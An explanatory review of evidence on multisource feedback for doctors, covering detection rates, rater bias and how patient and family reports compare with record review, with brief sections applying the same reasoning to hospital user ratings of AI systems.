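Raters in *Team observation* chose "needs serious attention" in 45 of 6,876 ratings (0.7%) and "some deficiency" in 360 (5.2%). *Team observation* reports that 11% of trainees received negative written comments and another 13% received mixed ones, and contrasts this with the 6% it says had negative marks. That 6% is a share of ratings rather than trainees, and a trainee with several forms has several chances to receive a bad comment, so the comparison is loose. It is still plausible that a rater who hesitates to tick a failing box will describe the problem in a comment.

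The developers had no other measure of behaviour to check the ratings against, and they acknowledged that using Team Observation to confirm its own validity would be "tautological". They argued that finding every underperformer may not be the main issue, since finding some shows trainees that a minimum standard exists. This is a fair defence of the system as an incentive, but it does not help the patients of trainees whom the system misses.

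The next form, TAB, flagged a larger share of trainees. Whitehouse, Hassell and colleagues, in *360 degree assessment (multisource feedback) of UK trainee doctors* (2007), tried it on 171 senior house officers, a former grade of junior doctor, at four hospitals in the English West Midlands. All were volunteers. They received 1,378 assessments, with a median of eight each:

| Concern ratings received | Share of trainees | Expected if concerns fell at random |
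|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| One | 21% | 29% |
| More than one | 15% | 7% |

The last column is a rough check on whether the concerns were more than noise. It shows the results expected if each of eight raters had the same 5.4% chance of recording a concern about any trainee, the rate that would leave 64% of trainees with none. Actual concerns were more concentrated, with about twice as many trainees as expected in the bottom row. This suggests that different raters were reacting to something real about the same trainees. But a single rater can record concerns in several of the four domains, which would produce some of the clustering without any agreement between colleagues.

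Only 23% of the educational supervisors said they had learned something new about their trainees. This is the study's closest measure of whether the feedback finds problems that would otherwise be missed. The supervisors may already have known about most of the problems, in which case the forms mainly confirmed them in writing. Alternatively, new information about nearly one trainee in four could be a good result for a short questionnaire, depending on what the supervisors learned. It could have been praise from the ward clerk as easily as a report of rudeness.

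Trainees reported far fewer problems in themselves than their raters did. When 834 foundation doctors rated their own behaviour on the TAB form, 12 recorded some concern about themselves. Their raters recorded some concern about 73 doctors and major concern about 23. The reported figure of 42% of foundation doctors who "correctly identified" concerns that others confirmed can only refer to the 12, which means that five of them were right. Self-assessment therefore identified at most 7% of the 73 or more doctors about whom colleagues had concerns.

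### Lawsuits and later careers

Malpractice claims offer a standard that does not depend on an employer's decision to refer a doctor. Janaka Lagoo and colleagues at Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, matched the 360-degree reviews of 264 surgeons at four academic medical centres to malpractice claims against them. Lagoo describes the findings in *Surgeons Behaving Badly and What that Means for Malpractice and Patient Care*, a blog post on the website of CRICO, the insurer that provided the claims data. Surgeons were more likely to have faced claims if colleagues said they snapped at others when frustrated or talked down to people, and less likely if colleagues said they were open to feedback and respected all members of the team.

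The link was statistically significant for several of the 23 questions, while chance alone would produce about one significant result. Surgeons in the bottom tenth on several questions were also more likely to have had at least one claim. But the study does not show that the reviews could identify the surgeons who face lawsuits. About 48% of all the surgeons in the study, or 127, had at least one claim, and the bottom tenth on any question contains only about 26 surgeons. Even if all 26 had a claim, the question would have identified only about a fifth of the surgeons with claims. If scores on the question were unrelated to claims, about 12 or 13 of the 26 would still have had one.

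The timing is also a problem, because the claims dated from 2000 to 2015 and the reviews took place in 2012 and 2013, so many of the claims came before the feedback. A lawsuit might have led to worse feedback by making a surgeon irritable or making colleagues think less of the surgeon. The team had no demographic information apart from surgical subspecialty, so it could not adjust for older surgeons having had more years in which patients could sue them. It also did not know how the claims ended. A claim shows that a patient or family was unhappy enough to take legal action, but it does not prove a lapse.

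HCPLive's *multidisciplinary feedback improves surgeons performance* covers a follow-up survey six months after all 385 surgeons in the original programme were reviewed. Most of the surgeons and department heads who replied called the feedback accurate, and 60% of these surgeons said they had changed their practice because of it. Only 118 surgeons replied, so that is about 71 people, or 18% of those reviewed. Surgeons who had received harsh feedback and rejected it may have been less inclined to answer.

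A better design would collect ratings first and then record which doctors later needed remediation or were disciplined. No study since 2020 appears to have done this with nurse or staff ratings. *Reading the Writing on the Wall* (Beason, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used the training files of 119 orthopaedic surgery residents who entered one American programme between 1978 and 2013. Three medical educators went through the files for documented problems, most of them about professionalism. The second most common problem was relations with healthcare workers, which affected 19 residents.

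A threshold of four or more documented problems identified 58% of the residents who later had an adverse outcome, with a false alarm rate of 11%. The number of problems predicted these outcomes better than scores on the specialty's annual knowledge test. However, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for these residents, so it will probably do worse elsewhere. The prediction is also partly circular, because adverse outcomes included failure to complete the programme, and programmes dismiss residents for problems like the ones in the files. Beason and colleagues call the sensitivity and specificity "insufficient to make definitive decisions".

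These files mostly contain the judgements of senior doctors, and nurses' ratings could add something different. *From the eye of the nurses* (Ogunyemi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2009) compared 1,642 anonymous nurse evaluations of 26 residents with faculty evaluations of the same residents and found correlations of only 0.065 to 0.119. Noise accounts for some of this, since the study seems to have analysed each nurse evaluation separately instead of averaging them. But senior doctors may also have less information to judge from. According to *A Unique Lens*, an article on what nurses can assess about residents, supervising physicians had reported being less able to judge how a resident explains problems or listens to patients.

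Nurses and faculty agree only weakly, so faculty judgement is a poor standard for testing nurses' feedback. A nurse who reports a lapse that the faculty never saw would be marked wrong. But the nurse may also have misread the situation, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the faculty missed something. Determining who is right requires evidence from outside both groups.

### What a flag is worth

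Even a fairly sensitive method can produce mostly false alarms if serious problems are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 doctors have a serious problem, and that MSF has the 28% sensitivity of the NCAS test. It would flag 5.6 of the 20 on average. If we assume that it also flags 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 doctors, and only about 10% of the 54.6 flagged would have the problem. With a sensitivity of 50%, the figure would be 10 out of 59, or about 17%.

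The general formula, with p as the share of doctors who have a problem, is

share of flagged doctors with a problem = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, which is also the number researchers know least about:

| False alarm rate | Doctors flagged by mistake | Flagged doctors with a problem, sensitivity 28% | Flagged doctors with a problem, sensitivity 50% |
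|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 36% | 51% |
| 5% | 49 | 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 147 | 4% | 6% |

Third-party nomination would make each flag less informative if raters chosen by the referring body flagged more than about 9% of ordinary doctors, compared with 5% for raters chosen by the doctors themselves. The hospital would still find ten doctors with a serious problem rather than five or six, but it would have to investigate many more people.

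A clean result is not very informative either. Before the feedback, each doctor has a 2% chance of having a serious problem. For a doctor who isn't flagged, that chance falls only to 1.5% if the feedback's sensitivity is 28%, or to 1.1% if it is 50%.

Like opinions about behaviour, tests with right answers can produce many false warnings. Beason and colleagues cite an analysis in which 89.9% of the orthopaedic residents who scored below the warning threshold on the annual knowledge test later passed their board examination. About one warning in ten was correct, even though both tests measured knowledge.

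A concern should therefore start an inquiry, as in the Alberta scheme, but it cannot settle one. Repeating the questionnaire is the cheapest next step, and the Foundation Programme requires it after an unsatisfactory TAB. If two rounds were independent, each with a sensitivity of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about two thirds of the doctors flagged both times would have a serious problem. But only five of the original 20 doctors with serious problems would be flagged both times, so the programme should not take a clean second round as proof that a doctor has no serious problem. In practice the rounds are unlikely to be fully independent, although asking new colleagues in a new placement helps.

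It would be more useful to ask the raters what happened, check dates and records, and watch the doctor at work than to collect more of the same kind of evidence. The developers of Team Observation considered agreement between two or more assessors "at least worthy of further enquiry". Trainees with poor results received skilled feedback and then closer scrutiny of both their good and bad behaviour, with no penalty to their careers. A hospital can tolerate many more false alarms if they lead to an uncomfortable conversation rather than the loss of a doctor's job.

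Whoever investigates negative feedback needs to know the workplace. *Paper trials*, a qualitative study of British revalidation, examined how colleagues appraise responsible officers, the senior doctors who recommend whether others should keep their licences. Appraisers often found negative comments hard to assess because they did not know the officer's organisation. Some suggested that the officer should first discuss the feedback with someone who did. An insider understands more of the context but may have reasons to protect the person or retaliate against them.

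### Known faults in an AI system

Hospitals could run the same kind of test on AI systems, with a better standard of truth than a referral. They could compare users' ratings of a version in which engineers have documented a fault with ratings of a version that engineers checked for the same fault and did not find it. To avoid the circularity in the NCAS test, the fault should have been discovered without relying on users' complaints.

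The hospital's choice of raters could bias the results in either direction. A manager who championed the purchase might name enthusiastic users, much as a doctor names friends, and one who wants to cancel the contract might name people who complained. Randomly sampling users from the system's usage log would avoid both biases. The patient results from NCAS are a reason not to clear a system on patient feedback alone, although patients who receive its output directly may see more of its faults than they see of a doctor's conduct towards colleagues.

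The base rate of serious faults could also be quite different from that for doctors. Medical schools and regulators remove some unsuitable people before a hospital employs anyone, while a newly deployed system may have had much less scrutiny at the site where it will work. Suppose half of such systems have a serious fault in at least one task, and user ratings detect 50% of the faulty systems and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. About 91% of the flagged systems would then have a serious fault, so a hospital would have good reason to restrict a flagged system while it investigates. But about a third of the systems with clean ratings would also have a serious fault, so good user ratings would not justify skipping expert review.

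## Studies of rater bias: who gives higher or lower ratings, and why

Some of the disagreement between raters follows a pattern: certain groups of raters give lower scores, or certain groups of doctors receive them. Researchers often call this bias, but most studies measure the gap without showing whether it comes from how strict the raters are or from what they have seen.

### Seniority and leniency

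In 2005 and 2006, a national multisource feedback programme in the UK assessed 577 paediatric specialist registrars (doctors in the later years of specialist training). The registrars picked their own raters, who returned 4,770 assessments. Archer, McGraw and Davies (2010), in *Assuring validity of multisource feedback in a national programme*, report that consultants gave significantly lower marks (t = −4.52). Senior house officers (t = 2.06) and foundation doctors (t = 2.77), who are both junior to the registrars, gave higher marks.

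A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, so it shows how confident researchers can be that a difference exists, but not how large it is. If the analysis treated each assessment as a separate observation, the share of variance that comes from a rater being a consultant is roughly t² / (t² + 4,770), or 0.4%, and the share for foundation doctors is 0.2%. Seniority explains very little of the disagreement between individual raters. It matters more for a trainee who invites no consultants, because adding raters does not average out the advantage.

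Rater leniency would rarely decide whether a trainee passed. Archer, McGraw and Davies calculated that an average of 4.3 from nine raters was enough to call a trainee satisfactory with statistical confidence, and second-year registrars averaged 5.08, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Leniency is a bigger problem for measuring progress. Fourth-year registrars averaged 5.18, only 0.10 points more than second-years, so the effect of slightly more lenient raters could be mistaken for two years of progress.

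The researchers conclude that "Unregulated self-selection of assessors needs to end", which would mean some form of third-party nomination. But trainees do not seem to be rigging the process on a large scale. *User perceptions of multi-source feedback tools for junior doctors* reports a survey of first-year foundation doctors, their raters and their supervisors in northern England. The trainees agreed most strongly that they chose raters who knew their work (4.50 out of 5), followed by raters they got on with (3.70). Expecting critical feedback influenced their choice slightly more (3.29) than expecting positive feedback (3.19). The paper also cites two earlier studies in which the selection of raters did not affect the ratings, whereas Brown and colleagues found that it did in their 40 pairs of forms. But trainees who choose people they get on with could receive lenient ratings without intending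 to cheat.

### Profession

Bullock, Hassell and colleagues (2009), in *How ratings vary by staff group in multi-source feedback assessment*, analysed TAB forms from 1,928 assessors about 226 junior doctors. Fellow junior doctors were four times less likely to indicate a concern, and administrators or managers three times less likely. Consultants and senior nurses were more likely to do so.

These differences are large enough to change TAB outcomes. Suppose that each of ten raters has a 20% chance of recording "some concern" about a trainee with a real problem. A TAB is unsatisfactory if at least two raters record concerns, so the trainee has a 62% chance of an unsatisfactory TAB. If two of the raters are instead fellow trainees, who are a quarter as likely to record a concern, and two are administrators, who are a third as likely, that chance falls to 43% for the same behaviour.

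A low rate of concerns could reflect loyalty among trainees, who may be filling in each other's forms, or simply less exposure to the problem. The pattern of answers across items can help to distinguish between severity and exposure. Brinkman, Geraghty and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Resident Communication Skills and Professionalism*, collected ratings of 36 paediatric residents (the American term for doctors in specialist training) from parents, nurses and attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise them. The figures below are the percentages of answers in the top category:

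| Item | Nurses | Attending physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting staff | 69% | 97% |
| Accepting suggestions | 56% | 82% |
| Teamwork | 63% | 88% |
| Demonstrating integrity | 75% | 92% |
| Planning care effectively | 52% | 33% |
| Anticipating needs after discharge | 46% | 25% |

The nurses were harsher about how residents treated colleagues but more generous about planning. This suggests that they had seen different things or had different standards for each, rather than being severe in general. Parents and attending physicians gave similar ratings on most items.

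Chandler, Henderson and colleagues (2010), in *Use of a 360-Degree Evaluation in the Outpatient Setting*, expected to find the same pattern among 66 residents at a children's clinic in North Carolina, but found almost the reverse. Nurses gave an average of 4.85 out of 5, supervising doctors 4.77 and families 4.53. The researchers suggest that clinic nurses, who work with the same residents for three years, have a different relationship with them than ward nurses, who see them for a brief rotation. So a hospital can't correct for nurses' bias by subtracting a fixed amount from their ratings.

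Chandler and colleagues also found no significant correlation between any two groups of raters, and took this as evidence that each group adds something. But they had only 83 family evaluations, little more than one per resident. With so few evaluations, the correlations would have been low even if families and nurses had agreed about which residents were good.

The professions may rate doctors differently because they depend on them for different things. *Ratings of performance in multisource feedback*, which compares how residents and nurses think about performance, reports that nurses classed residents who do not respond to calls as problematic. A ward nurse who needs an order has to wait with the patient until the doctor answers.

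### The doctor's training, specialty and contract

Some biases depend on the doctor's characteristics rather than the rater's. In *Factors associated with variability in the assessment of UK doctors’ professionalism*, Campbell, Roberts and colleagues (2011) used multiple regression to look for such biases in data on 1,065 doctors from the GMC study. This method estimates how much a score changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same.

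On the five-point scale, doctors' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points for patient feedback and 0.19 for colleague feedback. The table gives the estimated differences with 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Patient score | Colleague score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist rather than GP | −0.123 (−0.170 to −0.077) | −0.039 (−0.094 to 0.016) |
| Hospital medical specialty rather than GP | 0.020 (−0.005 to 0.044) | 0.091 (0.060 to 0.122) |
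| Qualified in South Asia rather than the UK | −0.077 (−0.123 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.107 to 0.033) |
| Qualified elsewhere in Europe rather than the UK | −0.031 (−0.068 to 0.006) | −0.089 (−0.142 to −0.036) |
| Qualified outside Europe and South Asia rather than in the UK | −0.056 (−0.088 to −0.025) | −0.058 (−0.105 to −0.012) |
| Locum (temporary) rather than permanent | −0.022 (−0.070 to 0.025) | −0.093 (−0.170 to −0.017) |
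| Asian rather than white | 0.001 (−0.039 to 0.040) | −0.075 (−0.135 to −0.014) |
| Female rather than male | 0.016 (−0.002 to 0.035) | 0.008 (−0.018 to 0.033) |

Patients rated psychiatrists one standard deviation lower, although this estimate comes from only 24 psychiatrists. Psychiatrists sometimes treat people against their will, which could lower their ratings through no fault of their own.

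Colleague scores also rose by 0.014 points for each increase of ten percentage points in the share of colleagues who saw the doctor daily or weekly. That share ranged from 6% to 100%, so a doctor whose colleagues mostly saw them less often could score half a standard deviation lower. In Alberta, by contrast, Hall and colleagues had found that familiarity went with lower ratings. Patient scores rose by 0.015 points for each ten-point increase in the share of patients who were white. Taken at face value, a doctor with only white patients would score 0.15 points higher than one with none, a difference of more than a standard deviation. The model cannot show whether patients from ethnic minorities received worse care or rated the same care lower.

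Campbell and Roberts's team found it "perhaps gratifying" that doctors' age, sex and ethnic group did not independently predict their scores. The data support this well for sex but are less reassuring for ethnicity. The difference in colleague scores between ethnic groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the researchers call it weak evidence of an effect. Ethnicity and place of training also overlap, so the regression divides any shared disadvantage between them. Adding the two estimates gives an Asian doctor who trained in South Asia a colleague score 0.11 points below that of a white doctor who trained in the UK, which is a larger gap than any single difference listed for colleague scores.

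Differences of this size would affect who gets flagged. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations below the average would flag about 2.3% of doctors, but about 6.4% of a group whose scores were 0.093 points lower, like the locums.

### Gender and ethnicity in ratings of residents

Studies disagree on whether nurses rate male and female residents differently. Massagli and Carline (2007), in *Reliability of a 360-degree evaluation to assess resident competence*, analysed 930 evaluations of 56 rehabilitation residents by nurses, allied health staff and medical students. Scores for male and female residents did not differ significantly, although senior residents scored higher than junior ones, so the form could detect differences between groups. Ogunyemi and colleagues found that male residents and senior residents were more likely to get negative evaluations from nurses.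 Negative evaluations were also associated with particular graduating classes and the obstetrical rotation, so gender was only one of several influences.

Brucker and colleagues studied nurses' written comments about emergency medicine residents. According to a journal-club summary by Down East EM, comments about women's ability and effort were more negative than those about men's, while comments about interpersonal behaviour showed no significant difference. The summary notes that the study took place in a single training environment, did not account for the nurses' own gender, and set no minimum for how much contact a nurse had with the resident.

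Different stages of training could explain part of the conflict. In *The Role of Gender in Nurse-Resident Interactions*, residents of both sexes said that nurses questioned women's orders and plans more often, but that gender mattered less as residents progressed. These are perceptions rather than ratings, but they suggest that a study of first-year residents might find a bias that a study of final-year residents would miss.

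Larger and more recent studies of ratings by faculty or training programmes, rather than nurses, also find gaps that change over time, though not always in the same direction. *Gender and Inconsistent Evaluations* (Brewer, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which male and female emergency residents started with similar scores but women scored significantly lower by the final year. *Association of Gender With Learner Assessment in Graduate Medical Education* reports that women's scores in internal medicine peaked in the second year and then levelled off, whether the assessor was a man or a woman. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Internal Medicine Residency Assessments*, which covers more than 9,000 residents, Asian residents and those from groups underrepresented in medicine began level with white residents, fell behind in the second year and had caught up by the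 end of the third.

Studies of gender bias in anaesthesiology ratings have produced conflicting results. A review, *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* (2026), cites one study in which women received lower ratings on 7 of 25 skills and another, of 14,376 Canadian assessments, that found no gender difference. *Impact of faculty and resident gender on milestone evaluations in anesthesiology residency* (2026) found that gender influenced ratings in an American programme, and offers reasons why the Canadian study found no difference. The Canadian assessors had been trained beforehand, and one of their forms covered a single interaction rather than a whole rotation. The gender analysis also included only evaluations with high scores, which may have excluded the ones where bias would show.

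*Beyond diversity recruitment*, a review about emergency medicine residents from underrepresented groups, recommends multisource feedback as one way to make evaluations fairer. This would work only if the additional raters do not share the faculty's bias, and no one seems to have tested nurses' ratings for ethnic bias on a comparable scale. The review also recommends that assessors write that a resident was 30 minutes late for a shift instead of "unprofessional", which is easier to defend because someone else can check whether the resident was late.

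### What raters can see, and the halo effect

Nikels, Guiton and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating Nonphysician Staff Members’ Self-Perceived Ability to Provide Multisource Evaluations of Residents*, asked 61 nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff at six clinics in Colorado what they could judge about residents:

| Behaviour | Not at all | Somewhat | Very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for clinic staff | 9% | 29% | 62% |
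| Communication with staff | 8% | 37% | 54% |
| Respect for patients | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Communication with patients | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| Clinical judgement | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Medical knowledge | 46% | 28% | 26% |

Nurses were more confident than other staff about rating residents' knowledge and clinical judgement. The most common obstacle was limited contact, which 86% mentioned. On the programme's actual forms, staff had often ticked "unable to evaluate" for specific questions, such as whether the resident respected a patient's religion, even though they could answer general ones about communication.

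Senior doctors also don't see everything residents do. One item in the study by Brinkman and colleagues asked whether the resident told children what was happening during an examination. *Using Multisource Feedback to Assess Resident Communication Skills* notes that attending physicians marked it "not observed" 59.1% of the time. At the hospital in the later study, where doctors held rounds with the family present, 72% of physicians' answers indicated that they could observe it.

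An "unable to evaluate" answer is useful because a rater who gives a score instead may be guessing. Chandler and colleagues asked nurses and doctors whether the resident apologised to them for inappropriate behaviour. Most of the residents presumably had nothing to apologise for, yet some raters gave a score. It is unclear whether these raters had received an apology or were rewarding a resident they liked.

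An example of the halo effect would be a rater giving a resident they like a high score on an item they never observed. A bad impression can also spread from item to item, which some researchers call the horns effect. Leniency raises a rater's scores overall, while halo makes one rater's answers resemble each other, so a charming doctor's dishonesty may not show up even on the question about honesty. Structured forms can reduce the halo effect by describing specific behaviour for each point on the scale.

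Raters also rely on hearsay to judge what they have not seen themselves. In the survey in northern England, 95% said they had observed the trainee directly on several occasions, but 48% of those using one form and 42% of those using TAB also relied on discussion with colleagues, and 16% and 11% respectively counted the absence of negative reports as evidence. The reliability formula treats whatever a doctor's raters have in common as a real difference between doctors, so a rumour that reaches all ten raters makes the scores look more reliable. A rumour can also lead two raters to report concerns about the same incident, which is enough for an unsatisfactory TAB.

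### Fear of reprisal and anonymity

Having to work with a doctor the next day can deter a nurse from criticising them. Anonymity is meant to remove this deterrent, but schemes differ in how much they offer. Whitehouse, Walzman and Wall describe an early British scheme in which senior house officers chose ten colleagues to rate them, each of whom had to sign the form sent to the postgraduate centre. Chandler and colleagues recorded only the rater's group. Neither scheme can show how much signing changes the scores, because all the raters signed in the first and none did in the second.

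In Colorado, 98% of staff said that lack of confidentiality did not concern them, so fear was not the main obstacle. People who fear reprisals might not admit it in a workplace survey, but staff did pass on criticism in other ways. About 65% of nurses had given residents negative feedback in person, compared with 20% of other staff, and 57% of all respondents had reported problems to the supervising doctor. Much of this criticism never reached the written evaluations. Nurses were also less likely than other staff to believe that anyone acted on their feedback (53% against 87%), so anonymity alone might not persuade them to write more.

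Anonymity also has drawbacks. An investigator cannot ask an unknown rater what happened, and a vague comment from an unknown person is hard to distinguish from a grudge. In a small team, anonymity may not work, since a detailed account of an incident identifies the only nurse who was present. TAB hides raters' names from the trainee but not from the supervisor. This avoids most of the first problem, because the supervisor can question the rater, but a trainee in a small team may still work out who wrote a comment.

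### Adjusting the scores

If a doctor's circumstances predict lower scores, a regulator could correct for them. For one characteristic, x, the calculation is

adjusted score = observed score − b × (x − average x)

where b is the change in score for each unit of x. In the GMC data, an average of 83% of colleagues saw the doctor at least weekly, and b was 0.0014 per percentage point. A doctor with only 43% would therefore get back 0.0014 × 40, or 0.056 points.

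This is fair only if b measures bias alone, but b also includes any real difference in performance that correlates with x. Suppose colleagues score locums 0.03 points too low out of prejudice, and locums deserve the other 0.063 points of the gap because they hand over patients less well. Full adjustment adds 0.093 to every locum's score, so a locum would appear 0.063 points better than a permanent doctor who performs equally well. Adjusting for contact carries a similar risk, because colleagues may see little of a doctor they have learned to avoid.

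Campbell and Roberts's team thought adjustment might be appropriate and potentially important, but said only an objective measure of professionalism could confirm how much of the variation is bias. A Pulse editorial went further, saying biased surveys would "wreck revalidation". Campbell objected in a published reply, *Clarifying our revalidation survey study*, that patients had rated Asian and white doctors equally after adjustment and that the results "support rather than undermine judicious use" of feedback. The editor accepted that the editorial had confused training in Asia with Asian origin, but still held that surveys with evidence of systematic bias should not currently be part of revalidation.

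Campbell is right about the patient scores, where the adjusted ethnic difference was practically zero. In his reply he does not discuss the lower colleague scores for Asian doctors, which the editor had raised. His broader argument is sound if feedback starts a conversation with someone who knows the doctor is a locum or a psychiatrist, but it would be much weaker if an automatic threshold decided who kept a licence.

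### Bias in ratings of an AI system

Contact could distort ratings of software more than ratings of doctors. A nurse usually can't stop working with a disagreeable doctor, but people who dislike an optional AI tool can stop using it. Sampling only this month's users would then miss some of its harshest critics, so the hospital should sample from a usage log that goes back far enough to include people who have stopped.

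Users also need a "could not judge" option for each item, and the hospital should publish how often they choose it. If 200 people rate a system's clinical accuracy and 150 of them are clerks, a high average mostly reflects how plausible the text sounded. The halo effect is probably strongest on the items that users cannot check.

Adjusting ratings is appropriate when the mix of raters changes. Suppose nurses give a system an average of 3.5 out of 5 and doctors give it 4.3, before and after an update. If nurses make up 30% of the first sample and 60% of the second, the overall average falls from 4.06 to 3.82, although neither group's average has changed. Weighting both samples to the same mix of professions removes this false decline.

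The hospital should report the two groups' ratings separately and ask the nurses what is wrong, rather than subtract the 0.8-point gap as though nurses were just harsh raters. The gap may exist because the summaries omit what nurses need. With ratings of only one system, the hospital can't tell whether these nurses rate every product low.

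## Comparisons of hospital reporting sources: what patients, families and staff notice that record review misses

When two groups rate a doctor differently, the scores alone cannot show who is right. Patient safety researchers can better tell which source is right because they collect reports of particular events and ask clinicians to judge each one. They usually use record review as the standard, with trained nurses and doctors reading patients' files for signs of adverse events, meaning harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) write in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* that researchers regard record review as the most useful way to estimate how often such harm occurs. It resembles expert review of AI outputs because the reviewer relies on a text and was not present for the events.

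### Families alongside full surveillance

*Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance* (Khan, Coffey and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of finding errors and harm among 989 patients at four American children's hospitals over about eight months. Research nurses and doctors read the patients' records daily and collected hospital incident reports and short surveys of staff. Research assistants also interviewed 717 parents and other caregivers, weekly and before discharge. They asked whether anything staff did or failed to do had made the child worse, or nearly had, and whether there had been any harmless mistakes.

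Parents described 255 incidents. The research clinicians classed 132 of them as safety concerns and most of the rest as complaints about quality, such as an unpleasant conversation with a doctor. They excluded 35 safety concerns that came from other parts of the hospital. Two physicians then judged the remaining 97 independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and confirmed 50 as errors or adverse events.

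In the table below, an error is any mistake, harmful or not, so a preventable adverse event counts in both columns.

| Confirmed incidents | Errors | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Found by any source | 179 | 113 |
| Found by families and another source | 20 | 25 |
| Found by families only | 19 | 8 |
| Missed by families | 140 | 80 |

If each incident is counted once, families were the only source for 20 of their 50 confirmed reports. Twelve were harmless errors, seven were preventable adverse events, and one was an unpreventable adverse event. In one case, staff diagnosed and treated fluid in and around a toddler's lungs 12 hours late, although a parent had reported rapid breathing and an odd sound from the chest much earlier. A medical record can show when staff made a diagnosis, but it may omit a warning they ignored.

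Interviews took three to five minutes when parents had no concerns and 10 to 15 when they did. That comes to roughly 77 hours of interviewing, or about four hours for each incident that no other source found. Clinicians also needed time to check the reports.

How much family reports add depends on what the hospital already does. At the three hospitals that supplied incident reports, families reported 25 errors and the incident reports contained five, with only one error in common. Family reports therefore look indispensable where a hospital has only an ordinary incident system, but more like a useful supplement where it also reviews records daily. A count of errors found by only one source means little unless the researchers say which other sources they used and how thoroughly.

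The confirmation is imperfect. Before discussion, the two physicians agreed on whether an incident was an adverse event, a harmless error or neither in only 68% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only eight adverse events were unique to families, classifying a few incidents differently would have changed the result noticeably.

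### Interviews after discharge

Adult patients seem to add more, although the evidence is weaker. *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (Weissman, Schneider and Weingart, 2008) studied 998 recently hospitalized patients in Massachusetts. Physicians classified events from telephone interviews and, separately, from medical records. Interviews identified at least one adverse event for 23% of patients and records for 11%, with a kappa of 0.20 for agreement between the two sources.

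These three figures are enough to estimate the overlap. If the two methods had flagged patients independently, they would have agreed on about 0.23 × 0.11 + 0.77 × 0.89, or 71%, of patients. A kappa of 0.20 means they also agreed on about a fifth of the remaining 29%, for a total of about 77%. To reach that total, both methods must have flagged roughly 5% of patients, interviews alone 18%, and records alone 6%. So the interviews missed about half of the patients whose records showed an adverse event, and the records missed about three quarters of the patients who described one. Even when both methods flagged the same patient, they may have identified different events.

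The record review found 11 serious, preventable events, and the interviews found another 21. However, nine of those 21 caused symptoms only after the patient had gone home, when the hospital was no longer keeping notes. For the hospital stay itself, the record review found 11 events and the interviews found another 12.

The physicians' approval of the patients' reports is also limited evidence that the reports were accurate. *Using Cognitive Probes in a Telephone Survey Asking Patients about Hospital Based Adverse Effects* (Clarridge, Weissman and colleagues, 2010) describes the larger survey behind the project, with 2,582 interviews about nine months after discharge. Patients made 1,011 reports, and physician reviewers kept 845 of them (84%). The reviewers had only the patient's account, so they could judge whether it was plausible and whether the underlying disease was a more likely cause,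 but not whether it was true.

A unique detection cannot be confirmed from the sources that missed it. If only the patient reports an event, the medical record does not mention it, so confirmation has to come from somewhere else, such as an infusion pump log or a second witness.

### Errors in the record itself

Record review also depends on the record being accurate. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues tested that accuracy indirectly in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020) by asking patients at three American health systems about the notes their doctors had written. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21% said they had found a mistake, and about 42% of these patients called the worst one somewhat or very serious.

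Only 22% of the people invited replied to the survey, and those who had found a mistake had more reason to reply. If none of the people who didn't reply had found one, the share would be 3.5% of the 136,815 invited. The true figure for patients who read their notes is probably between that and the share the survey found.

Bell and colleagues could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (24%), and medications or allergies (14%). An expert reading the note would have little chance of spotting the errors in some of the smaller groups. In 24 cases, patients described problems with the physical examination, including parts that the note recorded but the doctor had not done. Another 24 described conversations or actions that, according to the patients, had never taken place, such as a discussion of an injection's risks.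 To a reviewer, a note with such entries would look more complete than an accurate one.

In other cases the patient mainly paid closer attention. One patient noticed that a pathology summary, which was all the doctor had read, listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the detailed report listed three, a difference that affected the choice of treatment. Anyone with both documents could have found this error, so the case is at least as good a reason to have someone compare them as it is to ask patients.

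No clinician checked the patients' reports against the facts. A physician sorted them into categories, and the researchers call them all perceived errors. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* cautions that some reports may be disagreements between patient and doctor. A patient who says the note names the wrong foot is probably right, but one who objects to a diagnosis may be wrong.

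Patients also don't report everything they find. In the Swedish survey *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care Patients*, about 41% of mental health patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it, as did 42% of other patients. Giving patients an easy way to respond may help. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records and found that 590 concerned wrong, missing or disputed information.

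### Staff reports and complaints

Hospitals already receive many reports without running a survey. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and Alcalai (2010), in *Integrating Incident Data from Five Reporting Systems*, compared five sources at one institution: incident reports, patient complaints, risk management files, malpractice claims and executive walk rounds, in which senior managers visit wards and ask about problems. They sorted the incidents from all five into the same categories and found little overlap:

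- Patient complaints and malpractice claims most often involved communication.
- Malpractice claims also contained the most errors of clinical judgement.
- Walk rounds tended to identify problems with equipment and supplies.
- Incident reports highlighted identification errors, especially mislabelled specimens.

Differences in categories show that the sources draw attention to different problems. They do not prove that the other four sources missed any particular event, which would require matching reports of the same event across sources. Categorizing a complaint also does not confirm that it is accurate.

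Record review and staff reports seem to differ in a similar way. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites a Dutch report in which Wagner and others found almost no overlap between the events in the two sources. Events found in records more often concerned medical care by physicians than those reported by staff.

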